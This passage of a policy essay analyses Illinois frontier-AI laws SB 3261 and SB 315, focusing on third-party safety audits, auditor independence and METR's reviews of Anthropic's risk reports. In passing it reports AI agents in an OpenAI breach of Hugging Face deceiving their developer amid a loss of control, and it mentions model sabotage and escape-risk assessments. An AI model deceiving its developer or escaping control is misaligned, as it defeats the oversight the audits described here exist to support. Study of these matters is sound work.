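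The most likely explanation is careless drafting. The bill requires each company to have one plan, and "public safety plan" fits no other document in the bill, so a court could have read the phrase as shorthand for the whole plan. OpenAI could have replied that the legislature left out "child protection" for a reason. The expertise rule gives that argument some support, because it requires someone who understands the safety of foundation models but no one who knows about children. The broader reading seems better to me, but only on balance.

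Even on the narrower reading, the auditor would have had some role in child safety, because its checks on redactions and misleading statements covered everything the developer published under the bill, including summaries of child-safety assessments. It could have reported that a company had described its protections for teenagers misleadingly, but might have had no duty to check whether staff had put those protections into practice.

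### Who could have served as an auditor

The bill did not define "reputable", and the word excludes few firms. Homewood and colleagues list accounting firms, consultancies, law firms, security firms, AI audit firms and AI evaluation groups as possible reviewers. A well-known firm of any of these kinds would presumably have qualified, even if it had never examined an AI company. When lawmakers wrote SB 315, they argued over who should be allowed to audit.

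Section 35 required a third-party auditor, which would have excluded the developer's own staff. It had no rule on conflicts of interest, so the auditor could probably have been a firm that had helped write the safety plan, owned shares in the developer or earned most of its income from the developer. The penalties in section 40 applied only to developers and chatbot providers, so an auditor who wrote a dishonest report would have faced no penalty under the bill.

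Enron's collapse shows what can go wrong when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. The energy company's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $52 million from it in 2000, more than half of that for consulting and other non-audit work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still pay their auditors, but at listed companies a committee of independent directors now hires them, and the Act bars auditors from selling many other kinds of services to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms. SB 3261 would have copied the payment arrangement without any of these protections.

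An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides evidence that the arrangement matters. Factories there hired and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and those firms tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In the experiment, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings. The auditors became more truthful, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of payment. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging whether a company has followed a safety plan, so an AI auditor probably has more room to be lenient without being caught.

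Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors disclose their financial relationships, that people wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies, and that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want a body like the accounting oversight board, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Illinois could have added the disclosure rule with one sentence in the bill, but an accreditation body would have taken much longer to set up, and requiring accredited auditors in 2027 might have left companies with nobody to hire.

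Anthropic later adopted a stricter standard for its own evaluators than the one in the bill it had supported. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally, both of which Section 35 would have allowed.

### Following a plan and having a good one

Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its safety framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risks. Section 35 required only a compliance review, even though section 15(b) set a minimum standard for the plan itself. The auditor would have been the best-informed outsider on whether a plan met that standard, but would not have had to assess whether it did.

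A company can also change its plan. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes to the company's safety policy since its previous report. A compliance auditor would check the company's conduct against the new threshold without judging whether it was better than the old one. No independent party would have had to assess the company's published justification for the change either.

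The defence of a narrow audit is that nobody yet knows how to do the wider one reliably. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider can cleanly prove or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. An auditor asked to certify that a plan is adequate might therefore give little more than an opinion, but an auditor can check whether a company ran the 200 tasks it promised.

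That is a good reason not to make an auditor's approval a condition for releasing a model, but a weaker reason to leave adequacy out of the report altogether. An auditor could have described the plan's weaknesses and how confident it was about them, and the Attorney General could have decided how much weight to give the auditor's opinion. Homewood and colleagues list a false sense of security among the risks of inaccurate reviews, but an accurate audit could also create one if it gave a poor plan a clean report without assessing whether the plan was adequate.

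Even a narrow audit may improve compliance before anyone reads the report. Homewood and colleagues cite research that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and they add that reviewers can find violations the company has overlooked. This research is about audits in general, not frontier AI companies, so it supports only a cautious expectation that section 35 would have improved compliance. Audits also create security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A leak from an AI auditor could be more serious than most of those if it exposed a model's weights, although an auditor checking compliance would rarely need a copy of them.

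A yearly audit is also slow for this industry. Brundage and colleagues write that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its models, and they recommend extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), from the British research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least quarterly. A yearly check of the records is adequate for finding past violations of a promise such as running a particular test before each release, but it does much less to stop a dangerous release.

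### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In 2026, METR carried out a series of voluntary reviews of Anthropic's own risk assessments, the closest thing to a trial of outside auditing at the company. METR often judged whether the evidence was good enough, which SB 3261 would not have required an auditor to do.

For its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR examined an unredacted version of the report and the redactions Anthropic planned for the public version. Section 35 would have required a similar check of redactions. METR found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would have helped in some places.

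A second review, in May, was more critical. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the reasoning. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and poorly framed to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, but later evidence, including METR's own tests, persuaded it that the risk was low.

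METR expected Anthropic to change its public report in response, and published its original review alongside an updated one so readers could see its first findings. This is encouraging evidence that outside reviewers can improve a company's work. A pure compliance audit might have caught the miscounted answer as a misleading statement, but would not have had to assess whether a small survey could support such an important conclusion.

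The reviews varied in depth. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model, along with scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one Anthropic employee. METR was not paid, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's case on misalignment (the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend) using only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but a veto can influence what reviewers write even if the company never uses it.

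METR's most extensive work appeared on 5 November. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees, and had interviewed about fifteen people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a year of one person's time, a small expense for a company with $500 million in revenue. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens (units of model use) for the work.

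METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate was directly relevant to Anthropic's August risk report, whose public version acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

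METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was arithmetically defensible, but it understated the acceleration and left out the company's own doubt. This mattered because Anthropic used the speed of its research as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

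An auditor under SB 3261 could have made much the same discovery. Section 35 would have entitled the auditor to the private version if it was reasonably necessary for judging whether the public one might be misleading, and an auditor should look for differences between the two. Anthropic would have had a fair defence against a penalty, since its central estimate was below two. The auditor could still have reported the discrepancy, but only the company and, on request, the Attorney General would have had a right to read about it. METR disclosed it publicly about three months after the original report.

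METR could not fully explain its conclusions in public because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and it serves safety if faster competitors would make AI more dangerous, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa quotes METR admitting that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

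Some critics doubt that judgment. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The criticism of METR's ties is fair, but METR's published findings count against the idea that it simply approves what Anthropic writes. The point about revocable authority is stronger, because even a reviewer that publishes unfavourable findings can protect its access by not asking for documents it expects the company to refuse.

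### How the bill's audit differed from METR's review

SB 3261 would have addressed the problem of revocable access because a large developer could not have refused an audit. But it would not have protected any particular auditor, since the developer could have hired a different firm the next year. The table compares the bill's audit with METR's November assessment.

| | Audit in SB 3261 | METR's November assessment |
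|---|---|---|
| Why it happens | The law requires it every year | Anthropic agreed to it |
| Who pays | Presumably the developer | Nobody, apart from Anthropic's free tokens |
| Main subject | Whether the company followed its safety plan | How much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research |
| Access | Everything "reasonably necessary" | Extensive, but Anthropic could decline requests |
| What the public sees | Nothing, unless the company publishes the report | METR's conclusions, without most of the key evidence |
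| What the Attorney General sees | The full report, on request | No special access |

The main trade-off is between publicity and enforcement. METR could warn the public but could not compel Anthropic to do anything, and the arrangement gave no official a right to see what Anthropic had redacted. Under SB 3261, the Attorney General could have read everything and sued, but outsiders would not have known whether the auditor had found a problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the redactions as necessary to get METR's report at all, and endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the rest. Section 35(c) would have given Illinois a much simpler way to get an auditor's full report.

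Anthropic's later arrangements went further than the November assessment in some ways. By October it had given a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team had company equipment and workspace, though Anthropic could still require some redactions. Few annual auditors would get to know a company that well. But such arrangements cover only companies that volunteer, and the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer.

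A better statute could have combined the two approaches. It could have required the developer to publish a redacted audit report, with the auditor's opinion of the redactions, and to send the full report to the Attorney General automatically. The METR reviews suggest this would have been practical, since Anthropic allowed METR to publish critical findings and to disclose where redactions affected them.

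## How the audit requirement became law in SB 315

SB 315, now Public Act 104-0538, requires a yearly outside audit, but on different terms from SB 3261, the bill Anthropic had backed in April. The new law is stricter about who may act as auditor, and the public gets a redacted copy of the report. Companies may also redact parts of the copy sent to the Attorney General, which SB 3261 would not have allowed. The new law has none of SB 3261's child-safety rules and no ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

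The rival bills all missed the same deadline. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) shows that SB 3312 went back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, the day after the Senate passed SB 315. SB 3444 went back the same day. The last action FastDemocracy lists for SB 3261 is the extension of its deadline to 22 May, so that bill almost certainly went back too.

### The bills behind SB 315

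Most of SB 315's text, including its title, came from SB 3312, another bill by Edly-Allen. Transformer called SB 315 the same bill as SB 3261 under a new number, which is mostly wrong about the text but fair about the politics, since Edly-Allen sponsored both and both required an audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), which is SB 3312 as filed, calls a developer's safety document a "frontier AI framework" and lists ten subjects it must cover. SB 315 lists the same ten in the same order. SB 3261 covered similar subjects but arranged them differently, used another name for the document and added a separate list for chatbots.

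SB 3312 was very close to California's SB 53, and its clause on accepting federal standards still referred to incident reports "to the State of California". Edly-Allen's amendment of 11 May corrected the state. It also dropped plans for a public computing cluster called ILCompute and for a yearly review in which a state department would have recommended updates to the definitions of covered models and companies. In place of that review, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security can suggest changes to the law in an annual report. SB 3261 would have let the Attorney General update the definitions without waiting for the legislature.

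Unlike SB 3312, SB 3261 had an audit clause, but the idea was older than both bills. In February 2025, Rep. Daniel Didech, a Democrat, filed the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act (Illinois General Assembly, *HB3506*, 2025). It would have made developers hire a "reputable third-party auditor" every calendar year, and SB 3261 used the same phrase a year later. A House committee approved Didech's bill by 7 votes to 4, but it stalled that April. He took over as SB 315's chief sponsor in the House in May 2026.

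### How the audit clause changed in May

The first version of the audit clause, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 11 May, required an independent third party to audit the developer "consistent with best practices" but did not specify the auditor's qualifications. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that, at the committee hearing two days later, Senate Republican Leader John Curran said he saw nothing to stop "my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor". He was right that the text did not rule this out, though an auditor with no experience might have struggled to follow best practices.

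Anthropic testified in support of SB 315 at that hearing and claims to have been the first AI lab to back it. If so, it was probably first by only a few days, because OpenAI had endorsed the bill by the same week. Capitol News Illinois reported that later amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, as well as from Senate Republicans, the Secure AI Project and the state emergency agency.

Most of those changes came on 19 May in a second replacement text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026). The table compares its audit clause, which is now law, with the version Anthropic had testified for.

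| | Text of 11 May | Text of 19 May, now law |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2027 | 2028 |
| Auditor's qualifications | None stated | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting frontier-safety experts |
| Conflicts of interest | The auditor must be an independent third party | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result |
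| Confidential material | No special rule | The developer may restrict copying and note-taking, and require the auditor to work on its premises |
| Failures to report | Any the auditor identifies | "Material deviations" |
| What state officials can see on request | The report, with only the redactions that federal law requires | The report, with redactions for trade secrets, security and other listed reasons |
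| Deadline for publication | None | 30 days after the developer receives the report |

It is uncertain whose concerns each change addressed, though Curran's complaint clearly explains the new qualifications. The rules on confidential material are the kind of change a developer would ask for, but the emergency agency and the Secure AI Project also had reason to worry about leaks. Only the cut in what state officials can see is hard to defend on safety grounds, because officials enforcing the law are not competitors and the Act already exempts unredacted audit reports in their hands from public-records requests.

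The restrictions on note-taking could also prevent an auditor from meeting the "generally accepted auditing standards" that the same clause requires. An auditor normally records the evidence behind each finding so that somebody else can check the work, and a developer could make this very difficult. The Act doesn't provide for anyone to settle such a dispute. The auditor must describe its methods and the information it reviewed, so it could at least disclose the restrictions in its report.

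Edly-Allen filed two short amendments, the third and fourth, on 20 and 21 May. The third removed a sentence that would have stopped cities with home-rule powers, such as Chicago, from regulating how businesses disclose their use of AI to consumers. The Act still bars those cities from regulating frontier models. The fourth deleted two sentences on who counts as the developer when an unrelated company modifies a model. Those sentences would have made clear that the original developer was not responsible for the modified version. Without them, a company that releases its model weights for anyone to download is less certain where its duties end.

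On 21 May the Senate adopted all four amendments and passed the bill by 52 votes to 5. LegiScan's history of the bill lists no House amendments, so the House accepted the Senate's text unchanged. The House Executive Committee approved the bill 12–0 on 26 May, and the full House passed it 110–0 the next day. Didech then filed a motion to reconsider the vote and withdrew it on 29 May, which is why some records give that as the date of final passage. Curran and Cunningham, the sponsor of SB 3444, became chief co-sponsors on the day of the House vote. Tony McCombie, the Republican leader in the House, was also a chief co-sponsor.

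The near-unanimous votes are good evidence that both parties found the final bill acceptable. They are weaker evidence of support for auditing, since nobody voted on the audit clause separately. The House voted sixteen days after the first AI text was filed, which left little time to study it.

### The objections, and Didech's reply

The new rules on auditors did not satisfy TechNet, the trade group that had warned in April about Illinois becoming an outlier. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told the committee on 20 May that the bill would have private firms make "highly subjective determinations" about safety compliance, according to CNHI.

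TechNet's objection has some force, but the auditor has to decide only whether the developer obeyed section 10 of the Act, not whether a model is safe. Much of that is a factual check, such as whether the company's website has its framework and the safety summaries that must accompany a new model. Other parts require judgement. Section 10 prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk and permits only "necessary" redactions, so the auditor has to decide which statements are misleading and which redactions are necessary.

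The 19 May amendment probably made the auditor's work more subjective. Under the earlier text, the auditor would have reported every failure it identified. Now it has to decide which deviations are material and whether the developer "substantially complied". Financial auditors also judge materiality, but they can draw on decades of professional standards and court decisions, while an AI auditor in 2028 will have very little of either.

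Another critic, Kudon, objected that Illinois was abandoning the principle of "three states all following the same framework" in the first year of frontier AI laws. The disagreement is partly about how much weight to give the audit requirement. WTTW's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* describes the bill as functionally the same as the California and New York laws. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) also finds the three very similar in scope and substance, but identifies the audit as the prominent exception.

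The better evidence is that New York does not require audits, although some accounts say it does. If it did, Kudon's objection would be much weaker. MultiState explains that advocates had pushed for audits in the earlier laws but that the idea "didn't survive in either". DLA Piper calls Illinois the first state to require them, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls SB 315 the first such law in the country. Kudon was therefore right that Illinois went further than the other two states.

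Illinois's audit requirement goes further than the other two states' rules but does not conflict with them. A developer can write one framework and one set of safety summaries for all three states, then hire an auditor for Illinois. The audit costs money, but it does not force the company to operate differently in Illinois and California. OpenAI's "patchwork" argument was strongest against conflicting rules, and the Illinois audit mostly checks promises that a large developer has already had to publish elsewhere.

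There was still some doubt about whether anyone could carry out the audit requirement. Didech said lawmakers were "comfortable keeping it in the bill" because small specialist firms were already forming a market and the large international accounting firms were capable of the work, Capitol News Illinois reported. He was probably right about a narrow compliance audit, because an accounting firm knows how to check whether a company followed a written procedure and can hire a technical specialist to interpret the test results.

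His reply is less convincing if the auditor also has to judge whether a company's statements about catastrophic risk are misleading. The accounting firms have little experience with that question, and the specialist groups that have more are small. The Act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards," a phrase that has a settled meaning in financial auditing but no real equivalent in AI safety. The delay until 2028 suggests that lawmakers were not entirely confident about the market either. MultiState estimates that building the necessary expertise will take roughly a year and a half.

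The Act also sets looser qualifications for auditors than some summaries suggest, such as Governing's, which reported that auditors would have to demonstrate technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The Act requires competence, but the only expertise it specifies is experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier-model safety. Unlike SB 3261, it does not require such a person to work on the audit itself. The audit report must list everyone involved, so a reader could notice if no such expert took part, unless the developer had redacted the names.

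### SB 315 compared with SB 3261

The final text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines a frontier model and a catastrophic risk in nearly the same way as SB 3261. Apart from the audit, though, it requires much less of developers than SB 3261 does.

| | SB 3261 | SB 315 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Frontier developers and large chatbot providers | Frontier developers only |
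| Child safety | A plan, published assessments and incident reports | No rules |
| Minimum standard for the safety document | It must be able to prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk | None |
| Ban on using or deploying a dangerously risky model | Yes | No |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after learning enough to form a reasonable belief |
| Auditor's independence | A "reputable" third party | No financial interest on either side, and no fee that depends on the result |
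| Publication of the audit | Not required | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days |
| Attorney General's access | The unredacted report, on request | A redacted report |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, or $50,000 for a chatbot provider | $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one |
| Start | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, except 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |

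The most serious loss from SB 3261 is its minimum standard. SB 315 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten subjects, publish the description and do what it says. A developer that follows a poor approach does not violate SB 315, though it would have violated SB 3261. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* quotes Edly-Allen as saying after the signing that the law puts "responsible safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe occurs". That overstates what the law does, because it leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer.

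A vague framework will also be easier to defend under SB 315. SB 3261 required a plan "in detail" and required the auditor to record any part too unclear to check, while SB 315 has neither requirement. An auditor could still decide that a very vague framework fails to describe the company's approach, but the company could reply that the Act requires only a general description.

SB 315 dropped SB 3261's child-safety rules entirely. Those rules would have required a company such as OpenAI, which runs a popular chatbot on its own models, to assess the risk to minors, publish the results and tell the state when a child died or was injured. Many companion apps would not have been covered anyway, because SB 3261's definition of a child safety risk left out any app built on another company's model.

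The incident-reporting rules changed to require faster reports of fewer kinds of events. A developer now has 72 hours to report, the same deadline as in New York, starting when it has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. That makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an internal investigation. However, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and by then the police may already know about it.

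OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face shows how the two bills' definitions differ. The breach hurt nobody, so under SB 315 the only plausible ground for a mandatory report would have been that the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Under SB 3261, the loss of control could have been enough by itself. A three-day reporting deadline is of little use for incidents that fall outside the definition.

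SB 315 gives the auditor more to check than SB 3261 would have. SB 3261's auditor would have checked the safety plan, the redactions and the company's statements. SB 315's auditor checks compliance with all of section 10, which also covers the summaries published with each new model and the regular reports to the state on internal use. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. That could be valuable, since a company can have an excellent framework but give the person in charge of it no power to delay a release. The audit still doesn't cover incident reports or whistleblower protection, which are in other sections.

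The independence rules are a clear improvement, but "financial interest" could be narrower than it sounds. In accounting, the term usually refers to interests such as shares and loans. If a court gave it that meaning, a firm could audit a developer while earning more from it for consulting and other work than for the audit, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron. The Act requires the auditor to disclose conflicts of interest among the audit staff and its procedures for managing them, but does not expressly require it to disclose its other income from the developer. The developer also still chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that seems to have led auditors in Gujarat to underreport pollution.

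SB 315 protects whistleblowers more than SB 3261 would have. SB 3261 would have stopped companies from using contracts and policies to silence employees. SB 315 also forbids retaliation against employees who work on critical safety incidents, and it amends the state's Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who discloses a violation in good faith. However, SB 315 mistakenly exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from public-records requests, when its whistleblower section is Section 20. The number may be left over from SB 3261, where Section 30 covered whistleblowers. A court would probably correct such an obvious error, but an employee deciding whether to report a danger should not have to rely on that.

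SB 315 also created a register of large developers, which SB 3261 had not proposed. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the cost of administering the law. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company with over $500 million in revenue. The register should still help the state learn which companies consider themselves covered, which outsiders cannot easily work out from the 10^26 threshold.

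### What the Attorney General will see

SB 3261 would have let companies keep audit reports in their files unless the Attorney General asked for them. SB 315 requires each large developer to send a redacted copy to the Attorney General and the emergency agency within 30 days. Officials who read it will see any material deviation the auditor found, unless the developer has redacted it.

The Act gives the state access to the report on request, but "with redactions", and the permitted grounds include trade secrets and cybersecurity. The Attorney General, who enforces the law, may therefore see little more than a journalist can. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and the redactions must be necessary, so the Attorney General could challenge them. The Attorney General could probably also demand the full report in a lawsuit, but might need to see it first to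 know whether to sue.

By combining two provisions, lawmakers could easily have kept trade secrets from competitors without keeping them from the state. Edly-Allen's first amendment gave officials everything except what federal law required the company to withhold, and the Act already protects unredacted reports from public-records requests.

The shortened biological-weapons test shows how the changes would work together. Suppose it happens in October 2028, after the framework rules have taken effect. The auditor finds that the developer ran only 60 of the 200 tasks it had promised, but claimed to have completed the test. The auditor must decide whether this is a material deviation, which it almost certainly is, and then explain the deviation "and its rationale". The report must therefore include the managers' worry about the competitor.

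The company has to publish that report within 30 days of receiving it. It might redact the number of tasks as a trade secret, but it would struggle to justify removing the finding itself. Customers, insurers and reporters would learn that the company had cut a safety test short, which they might never have discovered under SB 3261.

The Attorney General could then seek penalties for both breaking the framework and making the misleading claim. The maximum would be $4 million if a court treated these as a first and a subsequent violation, or $2 million if it treated both as first violations because no court had penalised the company before. Either sum is small compared with the profit from releasing a popular model early, so the publicity might well deter the company more than the fine.

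However, SB 3261 would have worked better if the framework promised only "appropriate testing", because its auditor would have had to record that the promise was too vague to check. Under SB 315, the auditor could report substantial compliance, and the company could publish a clean audit even though the promise meant very little.

### Existing rights to sue

SB 315 has no liability shield. Under Section 30, the duties in SB 315 add to those under other law and do not "limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Victims of an AI disaster can therefore still bring the negligence and product liability claims that SB 3444 would have taken away from many of them.

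The 19 May text also added a clause ruling out any private right of action for violations of the Act. The clause probably changes little, since Illinois courts seldom infer such a right when victims can already sue for negligence. A victim should still be able to use a violation as evidence in a negligence suit, because that suit rests on existing tort law, which section 30 preserves.

The published audits could make those suits easier to start. A plaintiff ordinarily has to sue before a court will order a company to hand over internal documents, but a public report that a developer skipped a promised test would give lawyers evidence from the beginning. A report that found no problems would help the developer by providing some evidence of reasonable care.

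Existing tort law matters more under SB 315 because the Act omits parts of SB 3261. In the earlier example, a developer follows its published documents but tests carelessly, and its model helps an attacker kill 150 people with a nerve agent. The developer has probably not violated SB 315, and its auditor may have given it a clean report. Under SB 3261, the Attorney General could have argued that the plan, the safeguards and the release were all unlawful. Under SB 315, only the victims' families could hold the developer accountable for the quality of its tests, by suing for negligence, a suit that SB 3444 would have blocked.

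### From signature to the first audit

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Incident reporting, whistleblower protection, the register and the ban on misleading statements begin on that date, and developers must start publishing safety summaries with each new model. A year later, developers must also publish and follow a framework and hire an auditor.

The extra year matters less for frameworks than for audits, because California and New York already require large developers to publish similar documents. A company that broke its own framework in 2027 would owe Illinois no penalty for the breach itself. It could owe one for misleading people about the breach, because the rule against doing so applies from the start.

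The first published audits may come well after January 2028. The Act requires a developer to hire an auditor "annually" but sets no deadline for the report. A company could hire one late in 2028, receive the report in 2029 and publish it a month after that. An auditor who began in January 2028 would finish sooner but would have only a few weeks of compliance with the new framework rules to examine. A company that first passes $500 million in revenue later gets 90 days after it qualifies, which depends on its revenue in the previous calendar year. A fast-growing developer could therefore train and release a very capable model before any auditor had to examine it.

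The emergency agency's tasks in the meantime include setting up the channels for incident reports, the form for the register and the fee that each large developer pays. It must also designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that developers may follow instead of the Act, but only if these require outside audits and incident reports at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. SB 3444 would have given a developer immunity from lawsuits for signing a testing agreement with a federal agency. Under SB 315, such an agreement would not be enough to replace even the state's paperwork. A developer that chose to follow the federal rules and then failed to meet them would be violating Illinois law.

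The federal government could still override the audit requirement. President Trump had already issued an order discouraging states from regulating AI, and in May he floated another on how developers report powerful models to federal officials, WTTW reported. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute, but Congress can override one. If Congress set national disclosure rules without overriding state law, developers would still need the Illinois audit unless the federal rules required a comparable one. The Act also has a severability clause, so a court could strike down the audit requirement and leave the rest of the law in force. The remaining law would be very similar to those in California and New York.

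## How the stand fits Anthropic's record and interests

When Anthropic opposed the liability shield in April 2026, its position matched what it had told California's leaders in 2024. Its support for mandatory audits was newer, and SB 3261 contained a kind of enforcement power that Anthropic had asked California to remove. Critics say the company keeps asking for rules that it can meet more easily than its competitors can.

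### What Anthropic asked for in 2024

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Brice (2024) reported in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* that developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut a model down completely and a yearly outside audit. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that Congress should regulate AI and that the bill would drive companies out of California.

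On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of an Assembly committee that it did not support SB 1047 "in its current form" but would if lawmakers made a long list of changes. It wanted them to drop a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and rules on computing prices and on the customers of cloud companies. It also asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report safety incidents. Its main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to sue a company over an inadequate safety plan before any harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best. Its own safety policy had taken months to write, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities.

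Anthropic proposed relying on liability after harm. Each company would decide what went into its safety plan. Before a disaster, the state could act only if the company failed to publish or follow the plan, made false statements about it or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a plan that fell short of best practice materially contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic called this shared liability "the core of the proposal".

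Anthropic explained the idea by comparing AI with a laptop. Courts would rightly not blame a laptop's manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned on the device, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent it. An AI developer can train a model to refuse to help, so Anthropic concluded that developers "owe a duty to investigate potentially catastrophic downstream uses" and to take reasonable measures against them.

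This proposal is close to ordinary negligence and far from SB 3444. In the earlier example of the nerve-agent attack that kills 150 people, the careless developer could have shared liability under Anthropic's proposal but would have been immune under SB 3444.

California's lawmakers adopted many of the changes, and on 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom. Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. The letter predates the dispute over SB 3444 by twenty months, but it contains a good argument against that bill. If the law required only publication, Amodei wrote, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. He also wanted stronger incentives, and listed greater liability for catastrophes, insurance rules and private regulators as ways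 to create them. SB 3444 would have combined publication with less liability, so Anthropic could hardly have supported it without abandoning this view.

Anthropic was much less enthusiastic about audits in its August letter. The amended SB 1047 would have let a state agency set binding requirements for auditors, who would also have had to judge whether a company had taken "reasonable care". Anthropic thought this might produce a well-functioning audit industry or distract auditors from safety. Elsewhere in the letter, Amodei named third-party auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable, so his doubts were about this audit rule, not auditing in general.

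SB 3261 fits the 2024 letters less well on enforcement. Section 15(b) would have let the Attorney General penalise a company for having too weak a plan before anyone was hurt, a power Anthropic had told California to remove. Other parts of the bill were closer to what Anthropic wanted. The ordinary reporting deadline was 15 days, and the bill did not mention injunctions, which Amodei had called "a vector for overreach". He had also predicted that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once the industry knew more about what worked. That could explain the change in Anthropic's position, but Fernandez's short statement in April did not address the change.

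### From disclosure to outside evaluation

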